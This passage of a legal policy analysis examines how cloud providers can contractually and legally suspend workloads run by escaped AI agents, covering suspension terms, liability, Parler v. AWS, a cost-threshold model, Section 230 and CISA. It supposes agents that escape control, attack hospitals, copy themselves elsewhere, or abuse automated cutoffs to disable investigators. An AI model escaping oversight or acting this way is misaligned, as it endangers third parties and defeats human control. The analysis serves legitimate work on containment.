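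Under the third-party doctrine, people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for records they voluntarily give to a business, such as the phone numbers they dial. Lu expects courts to treat computing hours, payment details and usage logs the same way. She argues that encrypted content should stay protected, based on recent Supreme Court decisions about the contents and location records of mobile phones. Courts have not settled this, and the legal scholar Orin Kerr argued in 2001 that encryption alone cannot create a right to privacy.

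A provider might argue that its customers agreed to searches in the terms of service. One court accepted this argument in a case where Microsoft had scanned files on OneDrive, its storage service. But an appeals court decided that an email customer still had an expectation of privacy even though the company had a right to access the messages. Lu doubts that the current terms of AWS, Azure and Google Cloud are explicit enough. She also argues that forcing a provider to write software that breaks its own encryption would be compelled speech and violate the First Amendment.

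Lu is writing about routine monitoring of AI training, which raises more problems than most emergency work. Tracing an address, checking a bill, reviewing traffic and blocking a machine all rely on the provider's own records and controls, and a provider has its own reasons to keep attackers off its network. Handing a copied disk to the police is more difficult. Under the private search doctrine, officers may look again at what the company has already seen, but they may need a warrant to go further. Two appeals courts have held that officers went too far when they opened files that software had flagged but no employee had viewed. Two others have been more lenient. Having an employee review the files before the handover would help if the company can show that the review was not done mainly for the police.

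A customer who has lost control of an agent will usually consent to a search, which removes the need for a warrant. Courts also excuse the lack of a warrant in some urgent situations. The usual penalty for an unlawful search is that prosecutors can't use the evidence. That could ruin the case against a criminal who used AI to attack a hospital, but it would not reverse the agent's shutdown.

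## What cloud contracts let a provider suspend, and how fast

A cloud company can usually cut off a customer without a court order, but only if the customer's contract gives it that right. Most customers accept the provider's standard terms, which generally allow immediate suspension for a security problem. The largest AI developers negotiate their own contracts, and at least one provider has given up most of its right to suspend service in its contract with OpenAI.

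### The standard terms

Under its standard agreement, AWS (2026) may suspend a customer "immediately upon notice" if it reasonably determines that the customer's use poses a security risk to AWS or any third party. It may also suspend for suspected fraud, use that could expose anyone to legal liability, or a material breach of the agreement.

If a customer violates Google Cloud's acceptable-use policy, which lists what customers may not do with the service, Google asks for a correction and may suspend after 24 hours. It may suspend immediately to protect itself or its other customers, to comply with the law, or when it suspects that an outsider has gained access. It may also suspend immediately if a customer breaches any of a list of restrictions. That list includes the acceptable-use policy, so Google can apparently skip the 24-hour wait whenever it chooses.

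Microsoft's posted Azure agreement, dated March 2019, lets the company suspend a customer's service when the customer violates its terms or when suspension is reasonably needed to prevent unauthorized access to customers' data. Microsoft must limit the suspension to "the minimum necessary part" of the service for paying customers, but not for users on free trials.

CoreWeave, a cloud company specializing in renting out accelerators, gives itself the most freedom to suspend service. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2021) lets it suspend or terminate service if it decides "in its good faith discretion" that a customer has violated the policy, even unintentionally. The company's *Terms of Service* (2022) let it suspend reserved computing capacity as soon as it discovers a material violation.

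| | AWS | Microsoft Azure | Google Cloud | CoreWeave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main emergency triggers | Security risk to AWS or any third party; material breach | Risk of unauthorized access to customer data; violation of terms | Threat to Google or its customers; suspected intrusion; policy violation | Policy violation |
| Standard of judgment | Reasonable determination | Reasonable need, for data access | Reasonable belief, for threats; suspicion, for intrusions | Good-faith discretion |
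| Notice | Required, but suspension can follow at once | In advance, unless Microsoft reasonably believes it must act immediately | 24-hour request in the slow procedure; reasons on request in the fast one | None required |
| Scope | Any part or all | Minimum necessary part | Any part or all | Content, traffic or the whole service |
| Time to fix the problem | None before suspension; usually 30 days before termination | None guaranteed before suspension; usually 60 days before termination | 24 hours or none before suspension; usually 30 days before termination | None |
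| Restoration | No promise | When the reason for suspension ends | When the problem is resolved | No promise |

Google changed its terms in September 2026. According to ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks companies' terms, Google may now suspend some customers who seem unlikely to pay and terminate a contract immediately for a breach that it reasonably believes cannot be fixed. ConductAtlas lists no change to the rules on suspension for security reasons.

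### What AWS changed

AWS used to have broader power to suspend customers. Under a version of its agreement filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in 2017, AWS could suspend a customer "if we determine" that one of the conditions applied, and any breach was enough. AWS could also terminate the agreement immediately whenever it had the right to suspend.

The 2026 agreement requires AWS to "reasonably determine" that a condition applies, and the breach must be material, which roughly means serious enough to undermine the purpose of the contract. AWS can terminate immediately only if the problem can't be fixed or the customer hasn't fixed it within 30 days of suspension. The change log for AWS's *Customer Agreement* (2026) lists several rewrites to make the text easier to read but doesn't mention the suspension clause, so it is unclear when the wording changed. ConductAtlas'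 *AWS may suspend for material breach* (2026) found the new wording in the version dated August 14, 2026.

This makes little difference to how quickly AWS can act. Under either version, a victim's logs matched to a customer's machine would probably justify a suspension. But a customer can now argue that AWS's conclusion was unreasonable, so AWS has good reason to save the evidence it had when it acted. The new termination rule matters more to a customer who has lost control of an agent, because it usually gives the customer 30 days to fix the problem before AWS can close the account for cause.

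AWS's acceptable-use policy prohibits violating the security of any network or computer system, and AWS may disable any "content or resource" that violates the policy. AWS could therefore stop one attacking machine without suspending the rest of the account. It probably couldn't use the policy to avoid the reasonableness test when suspending a whole account, because the main agreement prevails if the two conflict.

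Prohibited content can take longer to remove. An earlier version of AWS's service terms gave customers two business days to remove it before AWS would act. A provider that treats an escaped agent as a content complaint could therefore wait through a weekend, even though the security clause would let it act immediately.

### When the customer has broken no rule

If an agent escapes its operator's control and attacks other networks from an AWS account, the operator has probably breached its agreement with AWS, even if it wasn't careless. Customers promise to ensure that use of their accounts complies with the acceptable-use policy, and they are responsible for all activity under their accounts, whether or not they authorized it. AWS doesn't have to prove a breach to suspend the account, because a security risk to a third party is a separate ground.

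The operator could object that this ground covers only "your or an End User's use" of the service, and that use by an agent acting against its instructions is neither. The objection seems weak because the operator started the agent and gave it the account, and AWS's rule on responsibility for activity applies regardless of who or what carried it out.

A harder case is an escaped agent that has not attacked anyone, such as a dormant copy on a rented machine. AWS's wording still seems to cover it, since a system can pose a risk before it does any damage. AWS would need some evidence, perhaps a warning from the developer whose model escaped. An agent helping someone build a weapon fits less easily under "security risk", by which AWS might mean computer security. The clause about legal liability is a better basis for suspension in that case.

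Google and Microsoft have less room to act against a dormant agent. Google's general security ground covers only dangers to Google, its customers and their users, and Microsoft has no general security ground. Either company would probably have to find a violation of its terms or show that the agent was using an account without permission. CoreWeave also needs a violation, but it has wide discretion over what counts as one. If an escaped model rented a machine through its own company and paid its bills, AWS or Google could end the contract without cause, but only with 30 days' notice.

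Notice is the main difficulty when the customer is malicious. All four sets of terms allow suspension for an attack, but Google's 24-hour procedure would warn the attacker, so Google should use its fast procedure instead. AWS has to give notice, but it can prepare the suspension first and send the notice as the suspension takes effect.

Google's suspension terms specifically cover suspected intrusions, and CoreWeave can suspend a customer even if the customer did not authorize the violation. For a customer whose credentials were stolen, the scope of the suspension matters most. Only Microsoft's terms require it to limit the suspension to what is necessary. AWS and Google can choose a partial suspension, but their terms don't require one.

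### What large customers negotiate

Standard terms often do not apply to the biggest customers. For instance, a signed offline contract overrides Google's online terms for the same account, and large companies and government agencies commonly have one. These contracts are usually confidential, but CoreWeave has filed two of its contracts with the SEC, with some passages removed.

CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI, signed in May 2025, reverses the usual rule. CoreWeave "may not suspend" OpenAI's service except in a few situations:

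- a law enforcement order, subpoena or injunction expressly requires it;
- a regulator with authority over CoreWeave makes a legally binding demand;
- the companies have agreed on a planned outage;
- an event beyond CoreWeave's control prevents it from providing the service;
- OpenAI has not paid undisputed fees; or
- OpenAI asks for the suspension.

An attack on a third party is not on this list. If OpenAI uses the service unlawfully or violates the acceptable-use policy, CoreWeave's only remedy is to have OpenAI cover the cost of resulting claims against CoreWeave, and the contract explicitly gives it no right to terminate for such use. CoreWeave might argue that the attached acceptable-use policy restores its right to suspend, since attachments take precedence over the main text in a conflict. That argument would probably fail, because the limit on remedies applies "notwithstanding anything"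 to the contrary in the agreement. CoreWeave would have a better case if an individual order form, which takes precedence over both the attachments and the main text, included a right to suspend.

Suppose CoreWeave noticed one of OpenAI's agents attacking a hospital from these machines. It could call OpenAI and ask it to request a suspension. If OpenAI didn't answer or refused, CoreWeave would have to wait for an order or break the contract. An informal request from the police would not be enough, whereas AWS's standard terms let AWS terminate a customer immediately to comply with "requests of governmental entities". Blocking only the agent's outbound traffic would be less disruptive, but it might still count as suspending OpenAI's use of the service. CoreWeave could try to invoke the contract's exception for events beyond its control by describing the escape as one. But that exception is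 meant for things like power failures and acts of war that prevent a company from performing, and CoreWeave would be choosing to stop service it could still provide.

CoreWeave might not learn of the attack. OpenAI must report certain security incidents within 72 hours, but the definition covers the loss or exposure of confidential information and access to subcontractors' facilities. An agent that broke into an unrelated company would not necessarily trigger the reporting requirement. CoreWeave is allowed to monitor its own systems for suspicious activity, but it is not allowed to look at OpenAI's data except to comply with legal demands.

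OpenAI has sensible reasons to want these terms. A mistaken suspension could interrupt a very expensive training run or a product that millions of people use, and OpenAI knows much more than CoreWeave about what its models are doing. The arrangement works well if OpenAI notices the problem and wants help, but badly if OpenAI is slow to notice, as it was in July 2026, because the contract prevents CoreWeave from suspending service on its own judgment.

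AI developers do not always get such strong protection. CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with Meta, filed in 2025, gives CoreWeave "sole discretion" to suspend service for emergency maintenance, for the security of its own or its suppliers' systems, or when a government demand requires it. This clause doesn't mention harm to outsiders either. But the contract incorporates CoreWeave's acceptable-use policy, and the public version of that policy allows suspension for unauthorized access to any system. CoreWeave therefore probably kept the right to suspend Meta's service on that ground, which it gave up in its contract with OpenAI.

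A third deal may contain an unusual emergency clause. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent a large data center in Memphis from SpaceX. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, wrote on X that the company "reserves the right to reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI harms humanity, Fortune (2026) reported. The condition was not in the press release, and Euronews (2026) could not confirm that it was in the contract. If it is, Musk's wording would be hard to apply at short notice, because it has no obvious test for what harms humanity and because Anthropic would have reason to question the motives of SpaceX, which develops competing AI models. SpaceX has disclosed a much slower termination right, which lets either company end the deal with 90 days' notice, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026).

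### From a legal right to an actual cutoff

A right to suspend immediately is useful only if someone at the provider learns of the problem and has the authority to act. The standard terms permit the provider to act, and CoreWeave's policy states that the company has no obligation to. The victim of an attack is usually not a party to the contract and can't use it to demand a response by a particular time.

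Providers receive reports of misuse through abuse desks, teams that investigate complaints and contact customers. ITPro's *AWS to expand Trust and Safety team amid fight against harmful content* reports that in 2021 AWS said its team acted quickly once it was "made aware" of abuse. But a process that starts with a complaint can start too late, even if the team then acts quickly. In one case, AWS disabled an Islamic State propaganda site after the Washington Post found it on AWS's systems.

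Automatic suspension is faster but makes mistakes harder to correct. In *Google intrusion detection problems*, an older account of a dispute with Google, Trotter complains that he could not reach a person after an automated intrusion warning. He argues that an attacker could take down a whole company by hacking one of its servers and sending out obvious attacks from it. An AI agent could use the same trick to disable an organization investigating it. Business Insider's *Google Cloud freaked developers out* reports a similar complaint from an administrator who said he had three days to verify the account owner's identity or risk permanent closure. Business Insider could not verify the story, and the customer seems to have resolved the problem. Neither account is good evidence of Google's current practice, but both illustrate why an automatic cutoff needs a person who can quickly reverse it.

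Standard suspension may also be the wrong response. According to Google Cloud's *Project suspension guidelines*, suspending a project shuts down its running workloads and locks out its users, who may include security staff trying to help. An abuse analyst who can only suspend projects would need a colleague who can isolate the machine instead, so that evidence is preserved.

Nights and weekends add further delay. Google tells project owners about a suspension by email, which they may not see until morning if it arrives at night. Under the OpenAI contract, CoreWeave must notify OpenAI immediately when it learns of a reason to suspend, but formal notices sent by email count as received only 24 hours later. Both companies therefore need someone who can be reached by phone at any hour and has permission to request a suspension.

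More senior staff are also likely to make the decision when the customer is bigger. An abuse analyst can probably suspend a $15-a-month account alone, but few companies would let that analyst cut off a leading AI developer without consulting executives and lawyers. The provider may lose revenue as well as the customer's goodwill. AWS can bill customers for charges they incur during a suspension, but OpenAI generally doesn't have to pay CoreWeave for service it doesn't receive, unless OpenAI's own breach was the sole cause of a legally required suspension.

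SpaceX has even more at stake, because Anthropic is due to pay it $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, after an initial period at a lower rate. *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, compares that amount, about $15 billion a year, with SpaceX's total 2025 revenue of $18.7 billion. Executives facing a loss that large would want strong evidence before suspending Anthropic, and collecting it could take longer than the emergency allows.

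## Liability for suspending the wrong customer

On May 19, 2026, Google Cloud mistakenly suspended the account of Railway, a company that runs apps and databases for other companies. *Incident Report* (Khanduri and De Arkland, 2026) describes the outage from Railway's side. Railway's monitoring raised an alarm at 22:10 UTC, and by 22:19 its engineers knew that Google had suspended the account. They filed an emergency ticket at 22:22, and Google restored access at 22:29.

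When Google lifted the suspension, every machine on the account was still stopped and the disks were inaccessible. The last disk came back at 23:54 and the network at 01:38. The dashboard was working again by about 04:00, and Railway declared the incident resolved at 07:58, nine and a half hours after the suspension ended.

The outage also spread to computers that Google did not control. Railway runs some customers' workloads on AWS and on its own hardware. These kept running, but the system that directs visitors to them depended on a list of routes stored at Google. Saved copies of the list began to expire at 22:35, and eventually nobody could reach any workload on Railway, wherever it was hosted. Later that night GitHub, which many developers use to log in to Railway, began to limit Railway's requests because so many were arriving. InfoQ's *Google Cloud Suspends Railway's Production Account,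 Causing Eight-Hour Platform-Wide Outage* adds that customers could not retrieve their own database backups during the outage.

A suspension of less than 20 minutes can disrupt service for a customer, and for that customer's own customers, for most of a night. A provider that temporarily cuts off a suspected AI agent should expect the same disruption if the agent shares an account with a working business.

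Railway says that Google acted automatically against many accounts without contacting Railway first. Google's side is less clear, but TechRadar's *We are livid and still trying to get all the details* (2026) reports that Google had detected a surge of abuse, particularly cryptocurrency mining, and had warned the affected users. Both versions could be true if the warnings went to other customers.

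### What a customer could claim

Railway has accepted responsibility for a design that let one supplier take down its whole platform. A customer that chose to sue instead would probably start with breach of contract, and that claim depends on the wording of the suspension clause. If the clause requires an actual violation, an innocent customer can win by proving there was none. If it requires only a suspicion or a reasonable belief, the provider can be wrong about the customer without breaking the contract. The customer then has to show that the belief was unreasonable, for example because a filter meant to catch cryptocurrency miners flagged a large hosting company and nobody looked at the account.

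American contract law also requires each side to act in good faith, but this duty rarely defeats a clear right to suspend. Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Amazon Can Freely End Book Reviewer’s Authoring Privileges* describes *Haywood v. Amazon*, a 2023 case in which Amazon had removed a customer's reviews and banned him from posting more. The contract let Amazon do this at its sole discretion. The court dismissed his case, holding that the duty of good faith cannot add new obligations to a contract.

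An earlier case is closer to an AI emergency because the company acted on another company's warning. According to Midpage's *Hard2Find Accessories, Inc. v. Amazon.com, Inc* (2017), Apple told Amazon that a seller was offering counterfeit iPad covers, and Amazon suspended the seller and withheld its payments. The seller lost its claims for breach of contract, bad faith and interference. It also lost against Apple, because the law protects people who petition the authorities or courts unless the petition is a sham. A cloud provider that suspended the wrong customer after a mistaken report from an AI developer could cite this decision, although it is unpublished and other courts don't have to follow it.

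Interference with business means deliberately disrupting someone's dealings with other people. In Washington State, where Amazon is based, the customer must prove that the provider had an improper purpose or used improper means, and using a contractual right in good faith is neither. The claim therefore adds little unless the customer can find a hidden motive, which is easiest to allege when the provider competes with the customer, as SpaceX does with Anthropic.

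Negligence, the failure to take reasonable care, seems to better describe an automated sweep that goes wrong. The Stack's *Google Cloud goes rogue again* reports that Railway says it spends about $2 million a month with Google. A quick check by a person might have prevented the suspension. But American courts usually expect companies with a contract to settle purely financial losses under that contract. Railway's users had no contract with Google, but they would also struggle to recover lost income, because negligence law protects people much more readily from injury and property damage. They would mostly have to seek compensation from Railway, even though it did not order the suspension.

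### Damage caps

A customer that wins may still recover very little. Standard cloud contracts commonly cap the provider's total liability at the fees the customer paid during the previous 12 months. They also exclude lost profits, lost revenue and damage to the customer's reputation, which are most of what a business loses when it goes offline.

Railway spends $2 million a month, so if its contract has the usual cap, Google's liability could not exceed about $24 million. The exclusion of lost profits would probably reduce it much further. Eight hours of service cost about $22,000. Railway might add the cost of its engineers' work that night and any refunds it owed its own customers, though Google could argue that the refunds are an indirect loss and that the contract excludes them too.

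Many American courts will not enforce a liability cap against a customer whom the provider harmed intentionally, and some also refuse in cases of gross negligence, meaning extreme carelessness. An honest mistake during an emergency is unlikely to count as either. A provider that ignored clear evidence of its mistake and left the customer offline for days would be more likely to lose the cap's protection, so its conduct after the suspension may matter more in court than the decision to suspend. Large customers can also negotiate a higher cap, just as OpenAI negotiated away most of CoreWeave's right to suspend it.

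### Parler v. AWS

The best-known American lawsuit over a cloud suspension involves Parler, a social network popular with conservatives. Parler had about 15 million accounts and had used AWS since 2018. According to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2021), AWS said it had repeatedly complained to Parler about posts that encouraged violence. When supporters of President Trump attacked the US Capitol on January 6, 2021, Parler was falling behind on moderation, and it later admitted to a backlog of 26,000 posts that potentially encouraged violence. On January 9 AWS gave notice that it would suspend the account at 11:59 p.m. on January 10, and Parler went offline that night.

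Parler sued on January 11 and asked the court to order AWS to restore its service during the case. Judge Barbara Rothstein refused on January 21. Parler had argued that AWS owed it 30 days to fix any breach. Rothstein noted that the next clause of the contract let AWS terminate immediately whenever it had the right to suspend, and that AWS could suspend for any breach. Parler did not deny that its users' posts broke the rules. Parler also claimed that AWS had conspired with Twitter to remove a competitor, but it had no evidence of an agreement, and AWS did not yet host Twitter's main service. Its claim that AWS had unlawfully interfered with its business failed because Parler had not shown an improper purpose.

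Rothstein also considered whether Parler would suffer harm that money could not repair. She accepted that being driven out of business can count as such harm, but noted that Parler had admitted damages could compensate for much of its loss. She did not rule on any damage cap, but her reasoning can easily disadvantage a suspended customer whose contract has one. The court declines to restore service because the customer can sue for money later, and the contract then limits how much the customer can recover.

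The public interest also favored AWS. Rothstein rejected any suggestion that AWS should have to host violent content so soon after the riot. A judge would probably be at least as reluctant to order a provider to restart an AI agent that might be attacking hospitals, even if the evidence against the agent were weak. If so, the provider's decision will usually stand throughout the emergency, and any later dispute will be about compensation.

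*Parler* is weaker support for a provider that has made a mistake. Parler had admittedly broken the rules, whereas a company in Railway's position would deny any breach and make the provider prove it. Rothstein also thought it made no difference whether AWS had suspended or terminated Parler, because the same conditions allowed both. The difference would matter under AWS's 2026 terms, which usually require 30 days' notice before termination, but the suspension itself would probably still be lawful.

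Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Court Rejects Parler's Demand That Amazon Host Its Services* says a contract claim against a hosting company is unlikely to succeed, because every hosting agreement lets the company suspend customers who break any of a broad list of rules. One of its two commentators still found the ruling unfair, because a promise of 30 days' notice means little if the provider can avoid giving notice by pointing to a breach.

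Parler dropped the federal case and filed a new one in a Washington state court on March 2, 2021. GeekWire reported that the 15 claims included negligence, defamation and breach of contract, and that Parler said it had lost hundreds of millions of dollars in annual advertising revenue. According to Law Street Media, Parler also said it had been offline for more than a month and was worth $1 billion before the suspension. The Chronicle's *Parler's Dispute With Amazon Headed Back to King County Superior Court* reported that Amazon moved the case to federal court and Rothstein sent it back that September. Neither of her rulings decided whether AWS owed Parler money. The case was still active in February 2022, when Parler (2022) announced a subpoena for Twitter's documents. A company that loses its main service may not last long enough to collect damages. Parler's former owner later went bankrupt,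 and a judge confirmed its liquidation plan in August 2025, according to Law360's *Parlement Technologies, Inc* (2025).

### Limits under UK and EU law

British customers have a better chance of avoiding a damage cap. Under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, a company that uses its own standard terms can rely on a clause limiting its liability for breach only if the clause is reasonable. The same test applies to a clause that entitles the company to provide no service, which might include a very broad right to suspend. Courts consider what the parties knew when they signed, how much bargaining power each had and whether the provider could have insured itself. A large business that could have gone to another cloud provider will find it hard to argue that the terms are unreasonable. The Act generally does not help a customer whose contract is properly governed by foreign law.

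The European Union leaves most of the law on this liability to its member states. In Germany, for instance, no one can exclude liability for intentional harm in advance, and courts review standard terms even in contracts between businesses.

The EU's Digital Services Act also requires hosting services, which can include clouds, to give a customer a clear and specific statement of reasons when they suspend the customer because its content is illegal or violates the host's terms. The statement must give the facts behind the decision, the law or contract term the host relied on, any use of automated tools, and the ways to challenge the decision. Customers can seek compensation if a breach of this duty causes them losses.

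This duty need not slow an emergency cutoff. The host must send the statement by the date the restriction takes effect but does not have to warn the customer beforehand, so it can isolate an attacker first and send its reasons the same day. The duty is harder to meet in an automated sweep, because a generic message to thousands of accounts would not give the facts about any one of them. It is also unclear how far the duty covers an escaped agent, because the Act is about information that customers provide, and a host might argue that it acted against a machine's attack traffic, not against content. Sending a statement anyway would take little effort, and writing one would make the host check its evidence.

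The Act also requires providers to be diligent, objective and proportionate when they enforce their terms. A provider that suspended a whole company when it could have blocked one machine might have trouble showing that its response was proportionate.

### When a provider will act

A provider rarely knows for certain that a workload is dangerous. Let *p* be the probability that it is. If the workload is dangerous, cutting it off prevents harm worth *H*. If it is harmless, cutting it off costs the customer *C*. The expected benefit is *pH* and the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*C*, so cutting off the workload is right for society when

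*pH* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*).

The provider bears only part of each loss. Let *h* be the part of the harm it would suffer if it failed to act, and *c* the part of the customer's loss it would bear after a mistaken suspension, including compensation and lost business. A provider that considers only its own interests will act when *p* is greater than *c* / (*c* + *h*).

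Suppose, for illustration, that the agent could do $1 billion of damage and a mistaken suspension would cost the customer $10 million. Suspension is then worthwhile for society if the probability of an attack is above about 1%. If the provider would lose $1 million from an attack and $2 million from suspending an innocent customer, suspension is worthwhile for the provider only if that probability is above about 67%.

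| | Harm averted | Cost of a mistake | Act when *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society | $1 billion | $10 million | 1% |
| Provider | $1 million | $2 million | 67% |

At a probability of 20%, a cutoff would prevent an expected $200 million of harm at an expected cost of $8 million to the customer. The provider itself would save an expected $200,000 and lose an expected $1.6 million, so it would leave the agent running. Any provider that bears a fifth of the cost of a mistake but only a thousandth of the harm would wait too long.

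The formula assumes a cutoff always works. If it had a 10% chance of stopping the harm, for example because the agent had probably copied itself elsewhere, society's threshold would rise from 1% to about 9%. The formula also treats the decision as all or nothing, though a provider can often choose a smaller step. Blocking one machine's outbound traffic might cost an innocent customer $100,000 instead of $10 million, which would lower society's threshold to about 0.01%.

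The cost of a mistake also varies enormously between customers, and an automated sweep may ignore this. Suppose a cryptocurrency miner would do $10,000 of damage. If a mistaken suspension would cost the customer $100, it makes sense to suspend an account at a 1% probability that it is running a miner. If it would cost $1 million, as it easily might for a company like Railway, the provider should be 99% sure. Having a person review the largest accounts would be a sensible compromise, provided someone is on duty.

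### Lost trust and liability to victims

Damage caps already keep the legal part of *c* low, so the fear of losing customers probably matters more. In its report, Railway says it plans to stop relying on Google for live traffic and keep Google only as a backup. If Railway took all its spending elsewhere, Google would lose about $24 million a year in revenue. With *c* at $24 million and *h* still at $1 million, the provider's threshold would be 96%.

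Other customers notice too. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund’s infra* (2024) describes how Google deleted the systems of a fund with $124 billion in assets. Its author republished it after the Railway outage to warn readers to have a backup plan. SSLMate, a small company that manages website security certificates, complains that Google has repeatedly suspended its access since 2024.

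Protection from lawsuits would not remove these costs. If $500,000 of the provider's $2 million were legal liability and the rest lost business, eliminating the liability would lower its threshold only from 67% to 60%. A fast apology, a full explanation and help restarting machines might do more, because they reduce both the customer's loss and its wish to leave.

A successful cutoff can also damage trust. If the provider stops an agent before it does any harm, the customer may insist that the agent was harmless, and outsiders may believe the customer. A provider that cannot prove the danger afterwards may lose *c* even when the cutoff was right. It would then act only if *ph* were greater than *c*. With *h* at $1 million and *c* at $2 million, it would never act, however sure it was of the danger. Saving the machine's memory and logs before shutting it down therefore protects the provider's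 business as well as the investigation.

Liability to victims could raise *h*, but American courts have been reluctant to hold companies liable merely for serving a wrongdoer. In March 2026 the Supreme Court ruled for the internet provider Cox, which record companies had sued over its subscribers' music piracy. Jones Day's *ISPs Off the Hook* (2026) explains that an internet provider is liable for a user's copyright infringement only if it encouraged the infringement or offered a service tailored to it. Knowing about the infringement is not enough. Before the ruling, Cox said a retrial could cost it as much as $1.5 billion, according to Insurance Journal's *US Supreme Court Backs Cox in Fight Over Pirated Music* (2026). The ruling reduced *h* to almost nothing for this type of claim.

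*Cox* is only about copyright. A hospital attacked by an AI agent would more likely sue the cloud provider for negligence, and its case would be stronger if the provider had ignored clear evidence the hospital sent. The hospital would still have to persuade a court that the provider owed a duty to a stranger, and perhaps overcome a statutory immunity. In the EU, a host that knows about illegal content and does not act quickly can lose its protection from liability, which may make *h* higher there.

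Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed that Cox should win but objected to the broader rule. According to The American Bazaar, she warned that it upends the incentives Congress had created. Copyright law offers protection to internet providers that cut off repeat infringers, but a provider that is unlikely to be liable anyway has little reason to earn it. The same could happen with AI emergencies if lawmakers protected providers that act but left those that do nothing with no risk of liability.

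Making providers fully liable to victims would cause the opposite problem. With *h* at $1 billion and *c* still at $2 million, the provider would cut off customers at a probability of 0.2%, a fifth of society's threshold, and many innocent businesses would go offline. The two thresholds match when the provider bears the same fraction of the harm to victims as of the customer's loss. In this example it bears a fifth of the customer's loss, so it would also have to bear a fifth of the harm, or $200 million.

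Providers also face pressure to act from outside the courts. Eric Goldman, the other commentator on the *Parler* ruling, points out that by continuing to serve Parler after the riot, AWS risked damage to its reputation, public and political criticism, and possibly criminal charges. These risks may explain why AWS moved so quickly in January 2021 after weeks of complaints. But they grew only after people had died at the Capitol. The reputational part of *h* is likely to be smallest before an AI agent has done visible damage, when a cutoff would prevent the most harm.

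## Existing legal protection for good-faith cutoffs

Several statutes protect companies that block or remove something in good faith, but legislators wrote them for other problems, such as pornography, pirated music and ordinary hacking. A provider that halts an AI workload and gets sued would have to persuade a court that one of these statutes applies.

### Section 230 and blocked software

Section 230(c)(2) of the Communications Decency Act, a US law from 1996, protects any "provider or user of an interactive computer service", a category defined broadly enough to include most cloud providers, hosts and content delivery networks. The first part covers action "voluntarily taken in good faith" to restrict access to material that the provider considers obscene, excessively violent, harassing "or otherwise objectionable". Immunity depends on the provider's own opinion of the material, so a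 provider does not lose it by making an honest mistake. The second part protects companies that give others the technical means to block such material, and it has no good-faith condition.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, applied the provision to software in *Zango v. Kaspersky* (2009). Kaspersky's antivirus program blocked software from Zango, which offered free videos and games to people who agreed to see advertisements. Zango sued for interference with its business and lost, because Kaspersky was giving its users a means of blocking. Judge Raymond Fisher agreed with the result but warned that a company could abuse this immunity to block a competitor.

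Ten years later, the court faced that accusation in *Enigma v. Malwarebytes* (2019). The two companies sold competing security programs, and Malwarebytes had started to flag Enigma's as potentially unwanted. The court held by two votes to one that the immunity does not cover blocking for anticompetitive reasons. But it also read "otherwise objectionable" broadly enough to include kinds of unwanted content that Congress could not have foreseen in the 1990s, which helps a provider that has found an AI agent's attack tools. In 2023 the same court revived much of Enigma's case, because calling a program "malicious" and a "threat" is a factual claim that may be false.

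*Enigma* is a problem for cloud companies that also develop AI, such as Google, Microsoft, Amazon and SpaceX. If one of them suspended a rival's agent, the rival could sue and allege that the emergency was a pretext. The case would probably survive an early motion to dismiss, since good faith usually depends on facts that come out later. The provider should also word its explanation of the suspension carefully, because "this machine scanned a hospital's network 4,000 times" is easier to defend than "this customer's product is malicious".

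### Is a running program "material"?

*Zango* and *Enigma* both involved programs, and neither court objected to treating a program as "material". But the antivirus companies blocked software on computers whose owners had chosen to install a filter. A cloud company that pauses a virtual machine stops a customer's own computation, and there may be no audience whose access it restricts. The statute's adjectives also describe things people see or read.

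In *Song Fi v. Google* (2015), YouTube had taken down a music video because it believed someone had inflated its view count. A federal trial court in California refused immunity under this provision because YouTube objected to how the video had gained its views, not to its content. The same reasoning could also deny immunity to a cloud company, which usually objects to what an agent is doing, while the agent's code may look ordinary.

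The provision therefore fits some cutoffs better than others. Removing a model or an attack tool from a public hosting site is close to what Congress had in mind. Blocking an agent's outgoing attack traffic resembles spam filtering, and in *e360Insight v. Comcast* (2008) a federal court in Illinois protected an internet provider that had blocked a marketer's emails. Pausing the machine or suspending the whole account fits least well, and a provider should not count on immunity for either.

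A customer might also get around Section 230 by suing for breach of contract. In *Calise v. Meta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit let users pursue contract claims despite subsection (c)(1), which stops courts from treating a website as the publisher of other people's content. A court could rule differently under subsection (c)(2), whose broader wording bars liability "on account of" the blocking itself.

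### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is the statute that comes closest to covering an AI emergency. It lets private companies monitor networks, exchange information about threats and use "defensive measures". The United States Code's *Definitions* (2024) defines a defensive measure as an action, device or technique that detects, prevents or mitigates a known or suspected cybersecurity threat. Isolating an agent that is breaking into other companies' networks seems to qualify.

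Many other AI emergencies do not involve a cybersecurity threat in this sense, which requires a possible unauthorized effort to harm the security or availability of a computer system or its data. An agent that helps someone design a pathogen is not attacking a computer. The runaway agent that scanned a hobbyists' network from AWS probably falls outside this definition too. *Guidance to Assist Non-Federal Entities to Share Cyber Threat Indicators* (2024), from the Department of Homeland Security and the Department of Justice, excludes authorized activity that only causes trouble as a side effect, such as heavy use of bandwidth.

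The act also limits whose interests a company may defend. The United States Code's *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats* lets a company apply a defensive measure to its own systems to protect its own rights or property. The company may also apply one to another organization's systems, with written consent, to protect that organization. When a rented machine attacks a hospital, the provider is mainly protecting the hospital, which can't consent on behalf of the machine's renter. The provider could argue that it is also protecting itself, since other networks may block its addresses if the attack continues. A customer who has lost control of its own agent can give the provider written consent.

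A defensive measure also may not destroy, disable or substantially harm a system, or information on it, that belongs to someone who has not consented. The provider owns the server and the customer owns the data, and the act does not make clear how this exclusion applies when the two have different owners. The two departments' guidance describes the exclusion as protecting another entity's "information systems or data", which favors the customer. Blocking outbound traffic is the safest choice because it leaves the customer's data intact. It is arguable whether the act protects pausing a machine after saving its memory and disk, and it probably does not protect deleting the machine.

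### Permission without immunity

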